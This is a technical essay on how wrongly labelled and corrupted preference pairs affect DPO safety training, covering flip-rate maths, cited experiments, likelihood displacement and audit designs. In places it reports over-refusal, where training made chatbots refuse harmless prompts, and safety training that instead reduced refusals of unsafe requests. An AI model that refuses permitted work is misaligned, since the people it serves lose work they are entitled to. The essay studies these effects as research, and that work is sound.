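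In a more direct test, people would compare each corrupted safety response in a set with its original to find the mislabeled pairs. Researchers could then train one model on the hardest pairs a filter selects, and another on the same pairs with every mislabeled one replaced by a correctly labeled pair of similar difficulty. If the second model did much better, wrong labels would be the main problem. If both did badly, the pairs would be too hard even with correct labels.

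## What does a model learn from wrongly labelled pairs?

The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are and whether they agree with one another. Random errors mostly contradict each other, so the model learns a weaker version of the right preference. Failed corruptions rarely do, because the pipeline always marks the original as the winner. A model can therefore learn a consistent preference from them, possibly an unintended one.

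### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose an annotator compares many pairs of ibuprofen answers, one with the bleeding warning (A) and one without it (B), and accidentally swaps the labels on a random share $e$ of the pairs. How strongly will a model trained on these labels favour A?

The answer is easy to work out if one treats DPO as a classification problem, as Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do in *DeDPO*, a paper on image generators. The model predicts which response the label will favour, and it gives A a probability of $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of A. A share $1-e$ of the labels favour A and a share $e$ favour B, so the average loss is

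$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$. It reaches zero when the predicted probability of A equals the share of labels that favour A, which gives a best margin of

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

At a flip rate of 8%, the best margin is about 2.4. Without flips there is no best margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At a flip rate of one half, the best margin is zero, and the model learns to prefer B only if the rate is higher than that. The same result holds for a reward model.

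The margin stops growing because of how DPO's gradient weights each pair. At a margin of 2.4, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of about 0.08 and a swapped pair has a weight of about 0.92. Each swapped pair therefore contributes 11.5 times as much to the gradient as a correct one, in the opposite direction, but there are 11.5 times as many correct pairs, so the contributions cancel.

Careful annotators can also disagree. If a share $p$ of them would choose A, random flips change the share of labels favouring A to $p'$, where

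$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Below a flip rate of one half, flips move every preference closer to an even split but never reverse it.

The practical effect of a smaller margin depends on $\beta$, the constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its reference. If the model wrote A and B equally often before training, then at the best margin the odds that it writes A instead of B become $\big((1-e)/e\big)^{1/\beta}$.

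| Flip rate | Best margin | How often the model writes A, $\beta = 0.5$ | How often the model writes A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.44 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | −0.41 | 31% | 2% |

These figures are a best case because they assume plenty of data and a model that can't distinguish the pairs the annotator swapped from the rest. A model that makes many passes over a small dataset can memorise each pair separately, including the swapped ones.

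### Experiments with random flips

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added controlled amounts of noise to preference data for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. They used DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ on T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and was small by 2024 standards. An 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, both for the correct label of each pair and for whether the trained model's output was better than that of the same model before DPO.

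More noise always lowered the win rate. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered it by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The column for $\beta = 0.5$ in the table follows a similar pattern, falling 10 points between flip rates of 20% and 30% and 19 points between 40% and 50%. Only the pattern is comparable, because a real model chooses among far more than two responses.

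With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time, but with 50% wrong, it won less than half the time. Labels that are wrong half the time are random and in theory should leave the model unchanged, so the small loss probably comes from fitting chance patterns in the data.

The researchers also tried two less uniform kinds of noise. In one, errors were more likely when the two responses had similar scores. In the other, they added a random error to each score before comparing them. At the same noise rate, all three kinds did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters and the type doesn't. That conclusion is too broad for corrupted data, because a pipeline that always labels the original as better systematically favours a feature unrelated to quality, such as length or authorship, which none of the three kinds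 of noise does.

More recent results suggest that DPO can be less tolerant of wrong labels. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) flipped some of the labels at random for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO's score fell from 58.7% with no added flips to 56.2% with 10% of labels flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%.

The paper calls this score a win rate, but 58.7% is also the share of problems that the same method solves in the main results, where the model solved 52.3% before any preference training. If both figures use the same measure, DPO with 20% of the labels flipped left the model worse than before training. But in the 2024 experiments, training still helped with 45% flipped.

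Part of the disagreement may come from noise that was already in the data. An LLM judge had ranked the mathematics solutions, with some automatic checks, so "no added flips" doesn't mean "no wrong labels". If the judge had reversed a share $e_0$ of the pairs, adding a share $f$ of random flips would bring the total to

$$e_0 + f\,(1 - 2e_0).$$

If 15% of the pairs were already mislabelled, a figure invented for illustration, the 30% condition would contain 36% wrong labels. The rejected solutions were also hard negatives, selected because the reference model assigned them nearly as high a probability as the chosen ones. Swapping such a pair trains the model to favour a plausible wrong solution, which may do more damage than training it to favour a clumsy summary.

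The exact numbers in *TUR-DPO* warrant some caution. The paper gives no ranges for the scores under added noise. It also lists 64,000 training pairs for GSM8K, which has fewer than 9,000 training problems, although it describes making one pair per prompt.

#### Ranking well and writing well

The apparent effect of label noise also depends on what a study measures. Many studies test whether a trained model ranks held-out pairs correctly, but a model's ranking accuracy can differ from the quality of the responses it writes for users.

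In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use judgments of which of two preference pairs shows the bigger difference in quality. They train the model to give that pair a larger margin than the other. They tested two versions of this method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. One version used every pair equally often as the stronger member of a comparison. The other compared pairs at random, so pairs with a big difference in quality were the stronger member more often.

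The version with equal appearances ranked 80.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for the random version. But its answers beat those of ordinary DPO in only 57.8% of comparisons, compared with 62.4% for the random version. The version with equal appearances had become better at ranking close pairs and worse at ranking pairs with a clear difference. The team suspects that it overfitted to noisy labels on the close pairs.

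A study of label noise that reports only ranking accuracy could therefore miss a decline in the model's writing. If the held-out pairs come from the same corruption pipeline as the training pairs, they contain the same kinds of failed corruption, mislabelled in the same way, so a model that has learned these errors will appear more accurate.

### Failed corruptions all push the same way

Suppose a dataset contains 800 false contrasts, and a coin toss decides which response in each pair counts as chosen. Any feature that separates the two responses will belong to the chosen one about half the time. In the first update, where all pairs have the same weight, the pushes for and against that feature mostly cancel. The remaining push is typically about as strong as 28 pairs (the square root of 800) pushing the same way, and its direction is random.

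If the 800 pairs are failed corruptions, every label prefers the original, so the flip rate is zero when the labels are read as marking which response is the original. All 800 pairs then train the model to favour any feature that all the originals have and all the rewrites lack. Because no pair favours a rewrite, nothing in this group stops the margin from growing.

#### Learning to repeat a warning

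In the ibuprofen example, a failed corruption may delete only the second of two warnings, which leaves the answer just as safe but labelled as worse. The model can learn from many such pairs to say everything twice.

A simplified model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that in 920 of 1,000 pairs the generator deletes the only warning, and in the other 80 it deletes a repeated one. Let the model being trained have just two adjustable numbers. One, $w$, measures how strongly it favours having a warning at all, and the other, $v$, measures how strongly it favours repeating the warning. Both start at zero, and training increases them at rates proportional to

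$$920\,\sigma(-w) \quad\text{and}\quad 80\,\sigma(-v).$$

The useful preference grows much faster at first, and $v$ is only about 0.8 when $w$ reaches 3. By then, each of the 920 sound pairs has a weight of just 0.05, because the model already ranks the two responses as labelled. Each failed pair still has a weight of about 0.32, so the 80 failed pairs supply more than a third of the total push. When $w$ reaches 6, $v$ has risen to about 3.5, which is a strong preference for repetition learned from 8% of the data. If the 80 pairs had been ordered at random, $v$ would have stayed close to zero.

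A real language model doesn't store these preferences as two separate numbers. It might generalise from the correctly labelled pairs that more warnings are always better, which would strengthen the effect, or other training data might teach it to be concise. Still, the calculation shows that a small share of wrongly labelled pairs can have a growing influence as the model learns the rest of the data.

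Repeating a warning is a mild fault. In other cases, what the model learns depends on the traces the generator leaves when it edits a text. For example, the generator may tend to replace "your doctor or pharmacist" with "a healthcare professional". When it does this without removing anything important, the two texts differ only in wording, and DPO makes "healthcare professional" less likely. Correctly labelled pairs can contain the same traces, but they also contain a real flaw for the model to learn from.

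These traces would cancel out if rewrites were chosen about as often as they were rejected. Crome partly achieves this, because its upward edits put the generator's style in chosen responses too.

#### Flips with nothing to oppose them

A corruption pipeline can also produce flipped labels that follow a pattern. For example, the generator may delete advice to take up to twelve ibuprofen tablets a day, which makes the response safer, but the label still favours the original.

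Other pairs can correct this only if they favour the safe answer on the same point. A generator told to insert dangerous doses would produce such pairs, with the bad advice in the rejected answer, but one told only to delete safety information would not. The deletion generator's correctly labelled pairs teach the model to include warnings about bleeding, and a model can learn to do that and still recommend twelve tablets.

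The flip rate in the formula for the best margin is therefore the rate among pairs that bear on the same point, not the rate for the whole dataset. If 1% of all pairs are flips but they are the only pairs about maximum doses, the flip rate for maximum doses is 100%.

### A low average can hide a reversed category

Some categories fall between these extremes, with most but not all of their labels wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 400 are about doses. The labels on 60% of the dose pairs are flipped, perhaps because the original answers came from a model that often got doses wrong. Among the other 9,600 pairs, 2% are flipped. That makes 240 flips about doses and 192 elsewhere, an overall flip rate of 4.3%.

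A language model can easily recognise a question about doses, so it can learn a margin of about 3.9 in favour of the better response for most prompts and 0.4 in favour of the worse response for questions about doses. If it couldn't tell the categories apart, the formula would give a best margin of about 3.1 in favour of the better response for every prompt. A more capable model may recognise such categories more reliably and so learn the error more exactly.

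This would be hard to notice from an average score. A model that ranked every dose pair wrongly and every other pair correctly would still score 96% on a test with the same mix of topics.

Failure rates can differ widely between categories, as Don-Yehiya's annotators found with creative-writing and technical prompts. Most of those failures were not flips, but a developer who knew only the average rate could not have told which categories they were in.

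Labels can also be wrong more often than right on one criterion. In experiments by Yang's team, a small judge's labels produced a preference model that agreed with people about harmlessness less often than chance. Random flips below 50% would weaken agreement but should not push it below chance, so the judge probably made a consistent mistake. The result shows that a preference model can learn a reversed criterion, although the judge was choosing between finished responses, so its errors were not failed corruptions.

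### Evidence from labels with patterned errors

The two closest training studies examine errors made by automatic annotators, but neither isolates failed corruptions in safety data. The prediction about repeated warnings therefore comes from analysing the loss function, not from observing a trained language model.

#### Patterned errors in image preferences

Pham and colleagues studied text-to-image models. They took 5,000 pairs of images with human preference labels, kept those labels for 1,250 pairs, and used other models to label the remaining 3,750. Their main annotator was Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. On a held-out sample, its labels matched people's for just over 80% of pairs.

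The team found a pattern in the prompts where Qwen and people disagreed. Qwen tended to prefer the image that followed the requested artistic style, while people tended to prefer the more photorealistic image, even when the prompt asked for a painting or the image left out some details. The paper illustrates this with four prompts but doesn't count how many disagreements fit the pattern.

The effect on training was less clear than we might expect from this pattern. The table shows results for ordinary DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. The score comes from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer.

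| Labels used for training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 |
| 1,250 human labels only | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from Qwen | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human labels and 3,750 with 20% random flips | 21.49 |
| 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from CLIP | 21.46 |

Adding Qwen's labels made the result slightly worse than using the 1,250 human labels alone. Randomly flipped labels did more harm than Qwen's, although both sets were wrong about 20% of the time. This suggests that patterned errors are not always worse than random ones. Qwen may have erred mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, or PickScore may favour some of the same outputs as Qwen.

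CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text, agreed with people only about half the time, but its labels led to almost the same score as the random flips. The error rate alone therefore doesn't predict the damage. The results also differed between generators. With the larger SDXL, adding Qwen's labels raised the score from 22.57 to 22.61.

A further experiment fits the argument about patterns better. The team kept the 1,250 human labels and increased the number of pairs labelled by Qwen from about 3,800 to 98,800. Ordinary DPO improved from 21.71 to 21.82 at 8,800 pairs, then fell to 21.70 at 38,800 and 21.69 at 98,800. A larger dataset should make random errors easier to average out, but every new batch of labels repeats a patterned error.

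Another possible explanation for the decline is that the share of human-labelled pairs fell from a quarter to about 1% as the dataset grew. If the number of training steps stayed the same, training also used each human label far less often. A corrected loss, which uses the human labels to offset Qwen's errors, scored between 21.89 and 21.96 at all four dataset sizes.

#### A weak annotator supervising a stronger model

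*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) examined what happens when the annotator is less capable than the model it supervises. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote example solutions to GSM8K problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. The larger model outperformed the smaller one but copied some of its mistakes. The larger model then went through several rounds of DPO, in which another small model judged which of two sampled responses was better.

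DPO brought little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes made the model worse. Results were similar in all four settings, which also covered database queries, general instructions and a 70-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the researchers then replaced the small annotator with one that checked the answers and always chose the better response. With these labels DPO improved the model, even when it started from the same flawed imitation, so the unreliable comparisons were a major reason for the failure.

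The effect of $\beta$ suggests what kind of errors are involved. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference, improved results when the comparisons were perfect but worsened them when the comparisons came from the small annotator. With the small annotator's comparisons, DPO helped only within a narrow range of larger $\beta$ values. The study attributes this to *overoptimisation*, in which a model keeps improving by the annotator's standard after it has stopped improving by the real one.

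Purely random flips should not produce this effect with enough data. In the earlier table, the smaller $\beta$ gives more good responses at every flip rate below one half. Gao, Alon and Metzler likewise found that a larger $\beta$ generally failed to protect against their artificial noise and sometimes made results worse. Patterned errors are a plausible explanation for the difference, since a model that moves further from its reference can also move further towards whatever the annotator overrates. But the experiments used different models and tasks, and random errors in a small dataset could also lead to overfitting.

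The researchers also collected comparisons from people who had 30 seconds to a minute for each one. DPO with a small $\beta$ improved quickly on these labels and then levelled off. The overall pattern was closer to the one with perfect comparisons, which suggests that people could compare answers to ordinary instructions fairly well in that time.

*Iterative Label Refinement* proposes a method of the same name that uses the comparisons to revise the training data instead. When the annotator prefers a model's response over the one in the training data, the model's response replaces it, and a new model is trained on the revised data. This worked better than DPO in all four settings with the small annotator. The method improves the data as long as the annotator is right more than half the time, so it could still make the data worse in a category where most of the annotator's choices are wrong.

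One of the four settings included safety. Its training data combined 9,500 general instructions with 500 that called for a safe response, such as a refusal. The researchers anticipated that an annotator trained on unbalanced data might make systematic errors by learning to favour refusals, or to favour compliance, whatever the request. They therefore trained it on equal numbers of both kinds of response.

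That setting still can't show what failed corruptions do to safety. The model being trained wrote both responses in each pair, so neither was a damaged copy of the other. The test also combined 300 general questions with 278 unsafe requests and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, so a lower score could mean that the model had become less helpful or less safe.

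## What can go wrong when every label is right?

Suppose a developer has people check every corrupted safety response and throws out the failed corruptions. Every remaining label is correct, but it only identifies the better response in a pair for DPO. Training can still make the model less likely to produce the better response, and it can teach the model to recognise who wrote a text instead of whether the text is safe.

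### When both responses become less likely

The DPO margin depends on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so it can widen while both lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more.

Suppose a model starts with a log-probability of −40 for the ibuprofen answer with the bleeding warning and −42 for the copy without it. After training, the values are −45 and −75, so the model is about 150 times less likely to write the answer with the warning. The training run still looks successful, because with $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin has risen from 0 to 2.8 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses must have gained the probability these two lost, and the loss function doesn't control which ones.

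Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they give the same warning in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The DPO gradient shows when the chosen response loses probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

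$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term is the benefit of training on the chosen response. The second is a side effect of making the rejected response less likely, and it is large when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. If the second term is larger than the first, the chosen response becomes less likely.

Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and trained it with DPO to prefer one word over another. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

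This happens because of the model's output layer, which stores a vector for each word. In this experiment, other words gain according to how well their vectors line up with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction can remove much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction may point towards "Yes".

Some corrupted pairs resemble this experiment. If a generator changes "six tablets" to "twelve tablets" and nothing else, most of the contrast between the two responses may come from that one number. Training makes "twelve" less likely, but the probability it loses could go to "ten" instead of "six".

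#### Refusals that turned into compliance

The same researchers then tried to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. An LLM judge classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither response was a refusal, a reward model picked the better one.

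DPO on these pairs was meant to raise refusal rates but lowered them. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Those pairs are false contrasts when judged on safety, so the experiment's labels were not perfect. But the labels can't have taught the models to comply, because none favoured compliance over a refusal. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Displacement is a better explanation for these pairs, since DPO lowered the probability of the chosen refusals as well as the rejected ones.

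This explanation says less about the pairs in which neither response was a refusal. When the researchers trained on only those pairs, refusal rates also fell, although lowering the probability of two compliant answers should leave more probability for refusals. That probability must have moved to other compliant answers.

#### Measuring similarity with CHES

To find the pairs responsible, the team derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the internal vector from which a model predicts the next token. Let $A$ be the sum of these vectors over all the tokens of the chosen response, and $B$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

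$$\text{CHES} = A \cdot B - \|A\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The team tested it by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so near-identical wording is a poor guide to which hard negatives will cause it.

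The formula suggests that the type of corruption matters. It can be rewritten as $A \cdot (B - A)$, which depends on what the rejected response adds or leaves out. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between embeddings of the two responses were positive. If that also holds for corrupted answers, deleting a warning from the end makes the score negative and should make the chosen answer more likely, while adding a sentence that recommends twelve tablets makes the score positive and should make the chosen answer less likely. The team didn't test this on corrupted safety pairs, but in the high-scoring pairs in their data, the rejected response was often longer.

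When the team filtered the SORRY-Bench pairs to the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the model for the chosen response also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. So did training on human-labelled responses from a range of other models, where the chosen responses became more likely.

However, the filter removed false contrasts as well as similar pairs, because pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores. The experiment can't show how much each change helped. Refusal rates also began to fall again when the team kept more than 15% of the pairs, so a developer who paid for hard negatives might have to discard most of them.

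#### Displacement in later experiments

More recent work has found displacement without a loss of safety. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, took models from eight families that had no earlier safety training, taught them to follow instructions, and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO made Gemma 2 much less likely to write the chosen responses. Yet across the models, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers. It also led to more over-refusal and lower-quality answers.

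They also tested SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses safety labels to correct the data during training. It swaps the two responses when the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and discards pairs in which both are unsafe. The chosen responses still lost probability, so pairs that favor the unsafe response are unlikely to be the main cause of displacement.

The choice of pairs may explain why these models became safer while those in the 2024 experiment became less safe. Pairs of two refusals were common in the earlier data. GPT-4o-mini's audit of PKU-SafeRLHF implies that both responses were safe in only about 2% of pairs, so pairs of two refusals must be rare there if the audit is roughly right. The models in the later experiments also started with fewer refusals that training could remove.

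Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to use pairs of similar responses instead of filtering them out. Their method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. It then combines the results into an update. By "noisy" pairs they mean ones where the model gives the two responses similar probabilities, so the labels can still be correct.

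Other researchers address displacement directly by changing the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected response, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that don't drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Neither method depends on finding wrong labels.

### When the source gives the answer away

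A model can also learn the wrong lesson from differences between the two responses. *More is Less* provides the most direct evidence from safety training. Wang and colleagues used several methods to build preference pairs for the same 10,000 prompts, then measured how often the trained models gave fully harmful answers to 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The last column averages the results for all six models.

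| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset, model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |
| Larger open model's response, model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's response, model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
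| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best and worst from all eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |

All these datasets gave almost the same results on general benchmarks. Average scores for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.56 to 0.58, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the problem.

Label errors may account for some of the gap of about 40 percentage points between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own. In the first three rows, the model's own response is always the rejected one, without any check that it is worse. The models had already been through supervised safety training, so some of those responses were probably sound refusals, and DPO would have made them less likely. In the three "best and worst" rows, where a reward model picked both responses, adding other models' responses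 raised attack success by only 8 to 14 points. That is a fairer estimate of the harm from mixing sources, though the reward model's choices may also contain errors.

#### Did the models learn style?

The team thinks the models learned GPT-4o's style, which a simple linear classifier could easily recognise. They also trained the classifier on the other datasets and compared its loss with the trained models' safety. Models trained on datasets that the classifier separated very easily had poor safety, which fits the explanation. But models trained on datasets that were very hard to separate were also less safe than those trained on moderately separable ones. The team suggests that the hardest pairs differed too little in safety or had contradictory labels. Because the datasets differ in many ways, this correlation can't establish that style caused the failures.

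They also tried removing possible cues from the pairs that set a human-preferred response against a rejected one written by the model. Attack success was 51% before any change, 49% after matching the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% when using only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

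So none of these features was the main cue by itself. The model could still have used another feature, or switched to a second when the first disappeared. A stronger test would have removed all the style differences at once while keeping the difference in safety.

Corruption pipelines create a similar cue, because the original is always chosen and the machine's edit is always rejected. Even when the label is correct, DPO trains the model on traces of the editing as well as on the flaw. Crome's tie-labelled pairs are meant to cancel some of these cues. CLAIR puts the machine's edits on the chosen side, which reverses the cue without removing it.

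### Chosen responses that the model wouldn't write

Developers sometimes use polished refusals written by people or other models as chosen responses. These refusals can be safe and correctly labelled but still unlike anything the model being trained would write.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of refusals for training a 1.9-billion-parameter chatbot at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. With both, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was the model's ordinary answer. The first source was a collection of refusals written by people. The second was the model itself, which the team instructed to refuse.

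The human-written refusals had high *perplexity*, which means that the model assigned their wording a low probability. According to the team, training on them made the chatbot refuse too often and lose earlier abilities, while training on its own refusals caused neither problem. The team doesn't give refusal rates for the two versions, so this is useful experience from one development project but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

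The two refusals in the published example also differ in how closely they relate to the request, which is for instructions to make a computer virus. The model's own refusal mentions viruses, while the human-written one only declines to answer and invites another question. The human-written refusal would fit any prompt, so a model could learn to use it everywhere, even if its wording were natural. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of surprising wording from the effect of a lack of connection to the request.

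#### Selecting natural safe responses

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) presents NEST, a method that builds preference pairs from what the model already tends to write. NEST samples 50 responses to each prompt. One model gives each response a helpfulness score $r$, and another gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative for safe responses. Among the responses that are safe enough, NEST chooses the one with the lowest value of $r \cdot c$. For example, a helpful response with $r = 4$ and $c = -3$ scores −12, while a curt refusal with $r = -1$ and $c = -3$ scores 3, so NEST chooses the helpful response.

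NEST uses the most harmful of the 50 responses as the rejected response. If none is harmful, it rejects a safe response that is less helpful, which makes the pair a false contrast on safety even though the label is reasonable for overall quality. If no response is safe enough, NEST skips the prompt. This excluded 34% of prompts for Alpaca, an older open model with weak safety behaviour, and about 11% for the other two models tested.

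The team compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on the existing pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained every model further on ordinary instructions to see how much safety remained. The table shows the share of responses to AdvBench prompts that an LLM judge rated harmful.

| Model | Training pairs | After DPO | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Existing | 7.56% | 48.53% |
| Vicuna | NEST | 3.53% | 45.83% |
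| Alpaca | Existing | 66.32% | 86.79% |
| Alpaca | NEST | 58.05% | 84.35% |
| Mistral | Existing | 0.06% | 75.40% |
| Mistral | NEST | 0.19% | 71.28% |

NEST made Vicuna and Alpaca safer, while Mistral produced almost no harmful responses with either dataset. After further training, all the models lost much of their safety, and NEST's advantage was only 2 to 4 points.

Safer chosen responses may explain these gains more simply than natural wording does. NEST required the chosen response to be safe, whereas GPT-4o-mini judged most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. The existing pairs came from Alpaca-7B, and the Alpaca model in the experiment is a reproduction of it, so their wording should already have been fairly natural to that model. Yet NEST reduced that model's harmful responses by 8 points, the largest drop in the table.

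The team's supervised fine-tuning experiments give better evidence about the wording itself. The team found that a model learned one fixed refusal for all harmful prompts within about 100 steps, just as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. They also trained Llama-3-8B to explain why each request was harmful. After further training on mathematics problems, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 67.7% to 34.2%, compared with a fall from 60.6% to 16.2% when the model had been trained on fixed refusals.

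The same experiments don't support the claim that unnatural refusals increase over-refusal. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2%, compared with 9.6% for the model trained on explanations. Both models also trained on nine ordinary instructions for every harmful one, which may have kept over-refusal low. Li and colleagues observed the increase when training with DPO, so both findings can be correct.

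### An artifact that training didn't exploit

A difference that a classifier can detect may have no effect on a trained model. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) examines GooseReason, a dataset of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models to reason. Its makers removed an important passage from a real document, used it as the correct option, and had a language model write the wrong ones. As in a corrupted preference pair, the better text is always the original and the worse text is machine-written.

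Xin first trained a classifier to separate right options from wrong ones by five surface features, such as the number of rare words. It scored 0.562 overall and 0.416 on programming questions, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In all ten programming items that Xin inspected, the wrong option was a copy of the right one with a single change, such as a reversed comparison sign, so there was almost no difference in style.

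To test whether a model would use the cue, Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions and another on a version in which a language model had rewritten every option. Both then answered test questions with rewritten options. In a harder version of the test, one wrong option kept its original wording. If the first model had learned to pick unedited options, its accuracy should have fallen more than the second model's. It fell by 2.1 percentage points and the second model's by 2.7, so there was no sign that the first had learned the cue.

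The training runs were too small to rule out a shortcut. Each model was trained once, for 60 steps, and scored only 28% to 30% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%. The models had barely learned the task, so they may not have had time to learn a shortcut either. The difference between the two drops is also small, at about five of the 900 test questions.

The test also had a design flaw. The wrong option was machine-written even in its original wording, so those questions contained no human text. If a model had learned to pick human text, the test could have missed that shortcut, which it was meant to detect.

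The result is compatible with *More is Less* because the cue in GooseReason was weak, while GPT-4o's responses were easy to tell apart from the trained models' own. The training methods also differ. Xin's model only had to choose a letter, whereas DPO directly changes the probability of every word that differs between the two responses, so traces of editing have a more direct effect on DPO.

### A test for corrupted safety pairs

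A developer could find out whether a model has learned safety or the source by preparing four answers to each prompt and having people confirm whether each is safe. For the ibuprofen question, they would be:

| | Includes the bleeding warning | Lacks the bleeding warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | A | B |
| Generator's rewrite | C | D |

The same author writes A and B, and the same generator rewrites both, keeping other changes to a minimum.

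An ordinary corruption pipeline trains a model on A as chosen and D as rejected, so an answer's source always indicates whether it is safe. A second model would train on C as chosen and D as rejected, which both come from the generator, so it couldn't use the source to tell them apart. The two models should see the same prompts for the same number of steps, and the developer should repeat the training several times to measure chance variation.

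The most informative comparison on new prompts is between B and C, where the rewritten answer is the safer one. If the first model prefers B much more often than the second does, it has learned to favour original text at the expense of safety. If a classifier can tell originals from rewrites but both models reliably prefer C, the artifact is detectable but the models haven't learned to rely on it. Comparing A with C would reveal a preference for original text that is too weak to override safety.

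Finding no shortcut is weak evidence that none exists unless the test is known to detect shortcuts. To check this, the developer should train a third model on pairs with an obvious planted cue, such as the same harmless closing phrase on every rejected answer. If that model doesn't mark down safe answers ending in the phrase, the training was too short or the test was too weak.

The test should also record the probability of each chosen answer before and after training, because a model can rank C above B while becoming less likely to write either. The models should also write their own answers to both dangerous and harmless prompts, so the developer can count missing warnings and over-refusals. If the first model does worse than the second and its comparisons show a preference for original text, further label checking won't solve the problem, and the developer would need to rewrite the chosen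 answers too.

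## How can wrong pairs be found before training?

A developer can have people check a small random sample of pairs to estimate the noise rate, and use a program or a model to look for wrong pairs in the rest, since automatic corruption would save little work if people had to compare every pair. The developer can also run the program or model on the human-checked sample to see how far to trust it.

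### A blind audit

In a blind audit, annotators see the prompt and both responses in random order. They aren't told which response is the original, what the corruption was meant to do, or how the generator described its edit. They then answer a question about the intended criterion, such as "Which response would leave this user less likely to come to harm?"

| Annotator's answer | Finding |
|---|---|
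| The original | Correct label |
| No difference | False contrast |
| The rewrite | Flip |
| Can't tell | Pass to someone who knows the subject |

Without a "no difference" option, annotators would have to guess on false contrasts, and about half of their guesses would match the label. A dataset with 10% false contrasts would then look like one with 5% flips.

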